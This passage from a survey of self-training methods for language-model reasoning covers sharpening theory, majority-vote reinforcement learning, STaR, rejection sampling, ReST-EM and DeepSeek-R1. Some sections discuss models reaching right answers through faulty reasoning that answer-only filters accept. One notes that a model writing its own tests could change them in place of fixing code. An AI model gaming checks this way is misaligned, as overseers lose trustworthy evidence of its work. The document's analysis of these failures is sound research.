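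The reinforcement learning version can sometimes avoid depending on coverage by exploring, which means deliberately trying responses that the current model rarely writes. With exploration, the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with $d$ for a simple class of models whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, whereas the number the supervised version needs can grow exponentially. The proof requires the best response to beat all others by a fixed margin, and we shouldn't expect a full language model to be that simple.

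The guarantees in these theorems apply equally when $y^\star(x)$, the response the model rates highest, is wrong. Audrey Huang and colleagues tested whether highly rated responses tend to be right, using seven models and a range of mathematics, logic and science tasks. For every pairing of model and task, choosing the most probable of 50 samples was more accurate than taking one random sample, but it beat greedy decoding only for some pairings. In a few cases more samples made accuracy worse, either because the model was weak at the task or because the rule favoured short responses that left out the reasoning. Majority voting generally gave larger gains than choosing the most probable sample.

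They then fine-tuned on the selected responses for four of the more promising pairings. Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% over the original model's greedy decoding on the MATH benchmark, and by 2% on easier school problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint during training, so they are probably somewhat too high.

### Why extraction does not break the information limit

The starting model fully determines its most probable response $y^\star(x)$, so finding that response and training on it adds computation but no information about the right answers, as the data-processing inequality requires. Calculating the probability of a given response is fast, but finding the most probable response among all possible texts is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no fast general method is known. The loop searches over many samples during training so that later users need only one.

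Accuracy can rise while information is lost. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with probability 0.3 each. Full sharpening makes the model right every time, but its probabilities no longer show that the right answer was only slightly more likely than each wrong one.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Sharpening requires a model to be better at rating responses than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a number. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average accuracy of responses from $\pi$, and let $w(x, y)$ be a weight based on the model's own verification of response $y$. Reweighting the model's distribution gives $\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto w(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, and the generation-verification gap is

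$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi)$$

Suppose the weaker model checks its own attempts at the coat problem, and approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approved attempts are 55% correct, compared with 37.5% before, so the gap is 17 percentage points. The verifier makes many mistakes, but the gap is positive because it approves correct attempts more often than wrong ones. If it approved both at the same rate, the gap would be zero, whatever that rate was. With majority voting as the verifier, the gap is 37.5 points for the stronger model and minus 37.5 points for the weaker one.

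To measure the gap, Song and colleagues drew 128 responses per prompt and had the model verify them. A relative version of the gap, which divides it by the room left for improvement, grew with pre-training compute. On trivia questions it was close to zero. When they repeated the loop, the gains stopped after two or three rounds.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that whether a model can check a fact better than it can recall it depends on how often it has seen the fact. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. Every model learned to judge whether a statement was true before it learned to supply the answer, and the gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training. The trivia questions may therefore have shown little gap because most of them ask about facts that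 the model either knows well or hardly knows at all.

A gap of this kind does not always help a self-training loop. In the early phase, the models could recognise true statements supplied to them but almost never produced them. A loop at that stage could filter accurately but would have almost no correct samples to select, which is the coverage problem again. Davidson and colleagues also changed some facts after the models had learned them. The models then gave the new answer when asked but still judged both the old and new answers to be true, so a filter based on those judgements could not choose between them.

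### Repeated majority voting on two questions

For loops that reward agreement with the majority, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where the process ends. They use the same kind of objective as in the reinforcement learning version of sharpening, with two changes. The reward is 1 for a response that agrees with the vote and 0 otherwise, and in each round the penalty measures distance from the *current* model, not the original one. The exact solution for one round multiplies the probability of every response that agrees with the vote by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. If $p_k$ is the probability of the majority answer after $k$ rounds, its odds follow a simple rule:

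$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1 - p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p_k}{1 - p_k}$$

This example has two questions and $\beta = 1$, so each exact update multiplies the odds by 2.718. There are enough samples that the vote always picks the most probable answer. On question A, the right answer leads with probability 0.40. On question B, a wrong answer leads with 0.45, and the right one has 0.30. Other answers share the remaining probability.

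| Exact updates | A: right answer | B: leading wrong answer | B: right answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

On question A, the odds of the right answer rise from 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. On question B, the probability of every answer except the leading one shrinks by the same factor, so the right answer becomes less likely. Mean accuracy still rises because A gains more than B loses. It approaches 0.50, the accuracy of majority voting before any training.

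Responses that share the majority answer keep their relative proportions throughout, so if one in ten of the rationales leading to that answer is faulty at the start, one in ten is still faulty at the end.

### Does the theorem hold for single gradient steps?

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues states that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining distance multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises in every round. It also treats each round as a single gradient step, which is how developers usually train.

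For exact updates, the rate is correct only when $p_k$ is close to 1. Each update multiplies the remaining distance $1 - p_k$ by $1/(1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,p_k)$, which approaches $e^{-1/\beta}$ as $p_k$ approaches 1. At $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.59 for the first update on question A and eventually approaches 0.37.

For single gradient steps, the two assumptions guarantee neither the stated rate nor that the probability reaches 1. For example, if the probability starts at 0.40, rises by 0.05 in the first round, and rises by half as much in each later round as in the one before, it increases every round but never passes 0.50.

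The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the exact solution. This does give geometric convergence, but more slowly. The factor near the end is at best guaranteed to be $1 - \eta_{\min}(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$ and steps that cover a tenth of the distance, that is 0.94 instead of 0.37, so halving the remaining distance takes about eleven rounds instead of one. (The proof applies this factor as a bound from earlier rounds too, where it is too optimistic. A weaker bound based on the starting probability repairs the argument.)

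Plain gradient steps may not satisfy even the stronger assumption. When the penalty measures distance from the current model, both the penalty and its gradient are zero at the start of the round, so a single step is the same for every $\beta$. The steps also shrink as training proceeds. In the one-parameter version of the coat problem, a step changes the log-odds in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which vanishes as $p$ approaches 1, whereas an exact update always adds $1/\beta$. With a fixed learning rate, going from 98% to 99% takes about twice as many steps as going from 96% to 98%, so $p$ approaches 1 more slowly than at any geometric rate. Practical optimizers rescale their steps, so real training may be faster.

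The limit is better supported than the rate. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step to make the vote reliable. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. With the more usual eight samples per question, the vote can pick the second most likely answer by chance, and if that happens early enough, the loop may settle on that answer instead.

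The choice of reference model also matters. Many training setups measure the penalty from the original model throughout, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does. The odds can then rise by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ over the whole of training. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of the right answer would stop at 0.64 on question A and 0.17 on question B, for a mean accuracy of 0.41. This limit is weak when $\beta$ is small, since at $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000.

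### What the theory predicts for accuracy

If the theory is right, accuracy in a long training run should approach the share of questions on which the right answer was the most common one at the start. The largest lasting gain from the majority reward would therefore be the initial majority-vote accuracy minus the initial pass@1, which is 0.15 for questions A and B. This difference is the generation-verification gap when voting is the verification method.

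The ceiling applies strictly only to the end point, and mean accuracy can briefly exceed it before then. For example, if the right answer to one question leads with probability 0.60, while the right answer to another has probability 0.29 and trails a wrong answer at 0.30, the ceiling is 0.50. Under exact updates, mean accuracy rises from 0.445 to 0.497 and then 0.508, before falling back toward 0.50, because the first question improves faster than the second deteriorates. A small rise and fall can therefore occur even when the only problem is that some votes were wrong from the beginning.

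The theory also predicts that models with the same starting accuracy can end up with very different results, depending on how often their most likely answer is correct. Suppose three models each have a pass@1 of 40%. The first is always right on 40% of the questions and never right on the others, so the loop leaves it at 40%. The second gives the right answer with probability 0.40 on every question, and no wrong answer is as likely, so it ends at 100%. The third is also right with probability 0.40 on every question, but it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, so it ends at zero. Unlike average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy can distinguish these models before training, but calculating it requires gold labels for at least a sample of questions.

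Other self-rewards have different ceilings. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that the intermediate steps in correct rationales tend to point toward the final answer early and consistently, while those in wrong rationales take longer to settle. A reward based on this pattern could in principle favour a minority answer with steadier reasoning behind it. Its ceiling would be the accuracy of the responses it rates highest.

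These predictions all treat each question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every question. Exact updates on separate questions could never produce a model that gives the same answer to everything, unless that answer already led on every question, but training a shared network might. He and colleagues came close to this when they took 1,024 gradient steps on one fixed set of votes. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero, far below any ceiling set by the initial votes. Shared parameters can also help, since training on one question can correct the answer to another.

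An answer key removes the ceiling on any question that the model can sometimes solve. If the reward came from the answer key instead of the vote, the same three exact updates would raise the probability of the right answer to question B from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.76 and then 0.90.

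## Experiments that keep only reasoning with a known correct answer

If a model never answers a question correctly, filtering its reasoning with an answer key leaves no examples to train on for that question. Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) in March 2022 with an extra step that shows the model the answer to such questions before it writes its reasoning. The best-known later experiments with answer keys use much the same loop without that step.

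### How STaR works

STaR starts from a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten questions that do have worked solutions. One round goes as follows:

1. The model reads the ten worked examples and a new question, then writes one rationale and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the gold label and keeps the rationale if they match.
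3. On each question that the model got wrong, it tries again with the right answer marked in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale ends in that answer, the program keeps it but removes the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on the rationales from steps 2 and 3, and use the result to begin the next round.

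Step 4 always goes back to the original model, so only the generated texts carry over from one round to the next. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They repeated the rounds until accuracy stopped rising.

In the coat example, a model that always answers 40 would get the hint 39.60. It may then write that the second 10% applies to 44 dollars. Or it may write that the two percentages cancel, and still state 39.60 because the prompt contains it. The program keeps either rationale because both end in the correct answer.

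### What the hints added

Zelikman and colleagues tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five answer options each, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Worked examples in the prompt, no training | Trained on answers without rationales | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
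|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to the 73.0% accuracy of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that had trained on the answers alone. STaR's result is from its best round, so it is probably a little high.

With hints, accuracy was 3.7 points higher on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K it was only 0.6 points higher, or about eight of the 1,319 test questions, and the run with hints also lasted ten rounds longer, so this difference is not good evidence that hints helped. They had little chance to help on GSM8K because GPT-J rarely wrote a rationale that reached the correct answer to a problem it had failed, even when it was shown that answer. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA.

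The benefit of the hints also depended on whether each training example included the worked examples from the prompt. The 3.7-point gain comes from runs that included them. In runs that left them out, hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%.

Hints made the clearest difference on a third task, which was to add two numbers of up to five digits and write out each carry. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. With hints, it reached 32% after one round and learned several lengths at once, whereas without them it made progress on each length only after becoming good at the previous one. After 16 rounds, STaR's overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps.

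An alternative to hints is to sample more often at a higher temperature until a correct answer appears. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with neither hints nor extra samples. More of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and on the addition task the written steps became nonsense. The loop also needs a model that already performs better than chance. The older, smaller GPT-2 failed to start improving even on addition.

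### More samples per question

A year later, extra samples at a temperature of 0.7 did help. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used Meta's LLaMA models, which were much better at GSM8K than GPT-J, and a stricter filter. They first fine-tuned each model on the human-written solutions to the 7,473 training problems. Each model then wrote 100 solutions to every problem. A program discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they returned to the original pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on the human-written and generated solutions together. They called this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

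| Model | Human solutions only | With its own solutions added | Majority of 100 samples, human solutions only | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 55.4 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 55.2 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | not reported | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained about five or six points, closing between 41% and 50% of the gap to the accuracy they could already reach by majority vote. The 33B model gained nothing. It wrote the most correct solutions, 88.7 out of 100 on average, but they were mostly the same few solutions repeated. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted the training problems, so its samples added little to the human-written solutions.

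The benefit of sampling depends on how many different correct solutions it finds. When Yuan and colleagues kept all the duplicates, the models took much longer to train and did no better. The number of distinct solutions grows slowly with more samples. For LLaMA-7B, one sample per problem gave an average of 1.17 distinct solutions (counting the human-written one), 12 samples gave 2.20, 50 gave 3.94 and 100 gave 5.25. Three samples were enough for a gain of about two points, and each later doubling added a smaller gain.

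Pooling the solutions of the four smaller models gave more variety, with 12.84 distinct solutions per problem. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% accuracy after training on this pool, slightly above its earlier majority-vote accuracy. But this is no longer self-training, since much of the pool came from other models, including larger ones. Training the 33B model on a pool that included its own solutions raised its accuracy to 57.9%, but the pool from the four smaller models did not improve a 65B model.

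### More rounds

Yuan's team ran one round, but Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran several with Google's PaLM 2 models and left human-written solutions out of the training data. Their method, ReST-EM, draws 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems in APPS. It filters mathematics solutions with an answer key and code with test cases. The training set includes at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate it. As in STaR, each round fine-tunes the original model.

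On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for the small model and 6.3 for the large one, mostly in the first round. The large model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. To test whether repeating rounds mattered, Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many samples per problem, which reached 40.3%. Three rounds did better, as the theory of resampling predicts, but only by 1.6 points. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs, and in another test the model did slightly worse with 4,000 training problems than with 2,000, which they attributed to chance variation between runs. The 1.6-point difference could also be due to chance.

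On APPS, the second round made the model worse on both the APPS test problems and a separate programming benchmark, even though accuracy on the training problems rose in every round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH. An answer key ensures that the final answers in the training data are right, but a model can still overfit to the training problems. Restarting from the original model each round, rather than continuing from the latest one, gave similar results on APPS but substantially better results on the separate benchmark.

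The gains were largest on questions that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and smaller on those it nearly always or rarely solved. This fits the calculation for the coat problem, where the push from filtered training is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 0.5$.

For about 5,000 MATH questions, Singh and colleagues had both a human-written solution and at least one correct solution from the model. Training on one randomly chosen model solution per question gave higher accuracy than training on the human solutions. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself.

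### What online reinforcement learning replaced

STaR and ReST-EM generate a large batch of solutions and finish training on it before generating more. Online reinforcement learning draws new samples every few updates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this online approach as the foundation of recent progress in mathematics and code, where a program can check the outcome.

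The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. Over 10,400 updates, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over the trained model's responses reached 86.7%. DeepSeek used each batch of samples for 16 updates, so the model generated new data about 650 times, compared with three times in the longest ReST-EM run on MATH.

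The reinforcement learning method was GRPO. DeepSeek's version subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division gives more weight to questions the model gets mostly right or mostly wrong. In the one-parameter version of the coat problem, it changes the push from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The push for a question the model solves one time in 16 is then 48% as large as the push for one it solves half the time, instead of 23%.

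Only part of the rise can be credited to this change of method. DeepSeek-V3-Base is a far stronger model than PaLM 2, and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 updates. In the controlled comparison by Xiong's team, plain filtering with fresh samples came within four points of GRPO, which suggests that fresh samples account for much of the advantage.

Filtered fine-tuning is still in use. Researchers use STaR as a baseline, for example in *EpiCaR* (2026), which notes that STaR often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Developers use rejection sampling to turn one model's correct solutions into training data for another. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, object that this discards everything a failed attempt could teach. They instead join selected wrong attempts to a correct one, with a prompt to reconsider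 in between, and report better results than with correct attempts alone, especially on hard problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these methods judge a rationale mainly by whether its final answer is correct. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA, which asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The gold label is "train station", but "airport" is also an option. After training that included some hints, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, so the answer is the train station. It had learned that the hinted answer is always right, and the filter accepted the rationale because its answer matched the label.

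Flawed reasoning passes the filter more often when it is easier to get the right answer by accident. In the addition task, a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong sum. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word associations can raise that to about 30%. As a rough estimate, if GPT-J either reasons soundly and is right or else guesses, then at its starting accuracy of 36.6%, between 43% and 74% of its correct answers would be lucky, for guesses that succeed 20% and 30% of the time respectively. At 72.5% accuracy, the share would be between 9% and 16%. The first rounds would therefore have the largest share of lucky answers, and the data would become cleaner if the loop improved. But this estimate assumes that higher accuracy comes from sounder reasoning, and a loop could also become more accurate by learning better associations.

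There are few direct measurements of how often correct answers come with incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales that led to correct answers, and the raters were 30% more likely to rank a STaR rationale above one from the untrained model than the reverse. This suggests that the rationales improved somewhat, but it doesn't give an error rate. Singh and colleagues left hints out of their method because, in early trials, hints substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning, though they don't report by how much.

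Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, tested a remedy called CREST. For each rationale, the model answers one follow-up question per answer option, using the rationale to judge whether that option is correct. A sound rationale should lead the model to accept the right option and reject the others. The rationale about Billy would probably fail, because it gives a better reason to choose the airport than the train station.

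The strictest version of the filter keeps a rationale only if the original answer and all the follow-up answers are right. With Llama 3 8B, 42% of the generated rationales passed on CommonsenseQA and 74% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The share that failed doesn't measure how often the reasoning was faulty, because it includes rationales that gave the wrong original answer, and the model can get a follow-up question wrong even when the rationale is good.

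The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B with three kinds of training. The third column adds preference learning, in which the model trains on pairs of rationales to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. ReClor is a set of logic questions from graduate admission tests.

| | Filter on final answer | Filter on follow-up questions too | With preference learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
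| ReClor | 64.4 | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| ARC | 80.7 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.4 |

The stricter filter improved results on all three sets by less than two points, and the gains for a second model, Gemma 7B, were between 0.5 and one point. The best setting allowed some mistakes on the follow-up questions, but on ARC and CommonsenseQA even the strictest filter did better than no follow-up filter, despite leaving much less training data. This suggests that the discarded rationales were worse than the ones kept.

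Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the reasoning on 100 ReClor questions. The follow-up filter raised the average score for robustness, meaning sound steps without contradictions, from 2.66 to 2.92. When they then applied preference learning based only on whether final answers were right, the correctness score rose from 3.28 to 3.41, but robustness fell to 2.81. Basing some of the preferences on the follow-up questions instead raised correctness to 3.51 and robustness to 2.95. The differences are small and come from a small sample graded by another model, but they match the concern that rewarding answers alone can make the reasoning worse even as the answers improve.

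The same experiment also shows that STaR's advantage over training on answers alone does not hold for every model and task. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to give the answer with no reasoning, it scored 77.4% on ReClor, compared with 69.5% for their best self-trained version. On the other two datasets, the self-trained version was about one point ahead. Some of ReClor's test questions have known biases, so a model trained only on answers may be exploiting patterns in the answer options.

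### What developers report about production models

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), says that the 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on programming data generated by a larger model. But training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own generated data did not help and could even make it worse.

Meta then added execution feedback. Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, along with solutions. Programs checked the syntax and style of each solution, and the model wrote and ran tests for it. If anything failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Meta trained only on dialogues that passed every check, about a million in total. In about 20% of cases, the model had corrected a wrong first solution. Meta repeated the process over several rounds.

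Running the code against tests is an external check, but a weaker one than an answer key, because the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests. After a failure, it could change the tests instead of the code. The same misunderstanding of the problem could therefore appear in both and go unnoticed.

For mathematics, Meta filtered step-by-step solutions by their final answers and used Llama 3 to verify them. Meta then trained separate models to score individual steps and used these models to remove solutions with faulty reasoning, so it evidently did not consider a correct final answer sufficient.

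A stricter filter lowered benchmark scores when Meta used it on other programming data for Llama 3. Earlier versions of the model graded each response on correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with full marks. Scores fell mainly because this removed too many responses to hard prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. Any filter of this kind changes which questions the model trains on as well as which answers, and ReST-EM addresses this by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

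*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no scores for the 405B model before and after execution feedback. It also does not describe what selection, if any, Meta applied to the generated data in the unsuccessful attempt. To show that the execution check made the difference, Meta would have needed to train the same model on an equal number of dialogues without the check. People also supplied new preference judgements in each of the six rounds, so the overall process was not a closed loop.

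*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's account of its training the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed a similar recipe. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling on the resulting model to build a new fine-tuning set, and finished with more reinforcement learning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the fine-tuning set contained about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 other samples, such as writing.

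Scores from *DeepSeek-R1* show what happened at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and Aider-Polyglot is a programming benchmark.

| | R1-Zero | After first reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on the new set | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

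The third column combines the effect of training on filtered reasoning with that of the 200,000 other samples added in the same stage. AIME and CNMO scores rose by three or four points, and MATH-500 hardly changed. The AIME has only 30 questions, so four points is little more than one question. DeepSeek attributes the large gain on Aider-Polyglot to the other samples and to new software engineering data. It would have had to run the stage without the 600,000 reasoning samples to measure their effect, and with the same number of unfiltered ones to measure the effect of the filter. The comparison with R1-Zero is also hard to interpret, because R1-Zero went through none of the later stages and still has the highest CNMO score by more than nine points.

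Some of the reasoning that R1-Zero appeared to develop by itself may have come from other models. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pre-training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Testing whether the OpenAI answers contributed to R1-Zero's reasoning would require training a second base model on the same data with those answers removed.

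## Jiaxin Huang et al. (2022): one round of training on majority answers

STaR and its successors need an answer key for the training questions. In October 2022, seven months after STaR, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Google tried a similar loop without one. They treated the model's majority answer to each question as correct and trained the model on the rationales that led to it. Accuracy rose on all six of their datasets. Later papers call the method LMSI, short for "Language Model Self-Improved".

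### The method

The model was PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The team took the training questions from a benchmark, left out the answers, and added a few worked examples that people had written (eight for GSM8K). They ran one round:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes 32 rationales at a temperature of 0.7.
2. A program extracts the 32 final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
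3. The program keeps every rationale that ends in that answer.
4. It turns each kept rationale into four training examples with different formats.
5. The team fine-tunes the model for 10,000 steps, with 32 examples in each.

The paper illustrates this with a restaurant bill. A family orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar entrees, and tips 20% of the total. Two of the three rationales shown add the dishes to get 90 dollars and then reach 108, one by multiplying by 1.2 and the other by calculating the 18-dollar tip separately. The third omits the appetizer and gets 96. The majority answer is 108, so the model trains on both rationales that reach it.

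The four formats are meant to keep the model from overfitting to one style of prompt. In two, the model writes out the full rationale, and in the other two it gives only the answer. In each pair, one prompt includes worked examples and the other contains only the new question.

With 32 rationales per question, each in four formats, the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K could produce up to 956,544 examples. Training used 320,000, or about 43 per question. If the program kept an average of at least 11 rationales per question, training ended before one full pass through the data, so the model saw each question many times but mostly with different text.

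### Results on six datasets

Besides GSM8K and ARC, the team used DROP, whose questions require calculations based on a passage, and OpenBookQA, another set of multiple-choice science questions. In the other two, ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions the model did not train on.

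| | One rationale, before | One rationale, after | Majority vote, before | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

The smallest gains in majority-vote accuracy, 1.1 points on ARC and 2.0 on ANLI-A2, could be chance, since each of those test sets has only about a thousand questions. The gains on GSM8K are far too large to be chance. Training also reduced the computation needed for voting. On GSM8K, a vote over five rationales from the trained model was more accurate than a vote over 32 from the original.

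### How much goes beyond the old majority vote

On GSM8K, the original model scored 56.5% with one rationale and 74.4% by majority vote. Training raised the single-rationale score enough to close 95% of that gap. The original model could already exceed this new score by voting, so this part of the gain doesn't require any new ability.

The rise in the majority vote's accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1%, about 100 more of the 1,319 test questions, is harder to explain. If training had only sharpened the model's answers to each question, the vote would have stayed at 74.4%, because sharpening does not change which answer leads. More samples from the original model would not have closed the gap, since its accuracy had nearly levelled off by 15 samples. On OpenBookQA, ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, even a single rationale from the trained model beat the original model's vote, by 3.0, 0.8 and 3.9 points.

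Jiaxin Huang and colleagues' temperature experiment gives another reason to think that training did more than sharpen. The original model's majority vote was most accurate at a temperature of 0.7. They tried 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 with the trained model, and 1.2 worked best on both GSM8K and DROP. They attribute the change to lower entropy. Training had concentrated the model's probability on fewer outputs, so it needed a higher temperature to produce equally varied rationales.

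Suppose training had only raised every next-token probability to some fixed power and rescaled. The trained model at any temperature would then match the original at some lower temperature, so its majority vote could never be more accurate than the original's at its best temperature. With a power of 1.7, for example, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 would almost exactly reproduce the original at 0.7, and majority-vote accuracy would return to 74.4%.

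The team chose the temperature of 1.2 by comparing scores on the test questions, so gold labels had a small influence on the reported votes. This choice cannot account for much of the GSM8K gain, because accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher at all four temperatures.

Jiaxin Huang returned to this question four years later with Wilson and colleagues. They argue that training can improve on the model's original majority vote only if information moves between problems, which an account that treats each question separately does not allow.

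The experiment also lacks a control for the vote, since the team did not report training PaLM on all 32 rationales, right and wrong. Li's team later showed with SePT that training on samples drawn at temperature 0.7 sharpens a model even without a filter, so some of the improvement may have come from the temperature.

### Unseen tasks and smaller models

To see whether the gains carried over to other tasks, the team trained one model on questions from all six datasets and tested it on six others, where it generated one rationale per question.

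| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AQUA (algebra) | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| ANLI-A1 (inference from a passage) | 68.8 | 79.2 |
| RTE (inference from a passage) | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| MNLI (inference from a passage, two test sets) | 72.0 / 74.0 | 81.8 / 82.2 |

The largest gains were on ANLI-A1 and MNLI, which have the same kind of question as the ANLI sets used in training. Gains were only one to three points on AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE, which the team considers clearly different from the training tasks. AQUA and RTE each have fewer than 300 test questions, so the gains amount to about eight more correct answers on AQUA and three on RTE. The improvement on all six tasks is therefore weaker evidence of better general reasoning than it first appears.

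Fine-tuning on the rationales from PaLM-540B also improved smaller models. PaLM-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.0% to 33.4%, and PaLM-62B's rose from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above that of the original 540B model. This is distillation from a stronger model, not self-training, but it shows that the selected rationales were good training data even though no one had checked their answers.

The gains were much smaller when the team repeated the experiment with UL2, a smaller public model with 20 billion parameters. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.4% to 6.1% when it generated one rationale per question, and from 6.4% to 7.9% when it took a majority vote over several. Averaged over the six datasets, the gains were 0.4 points with one rationale and 0.9 points with voting.

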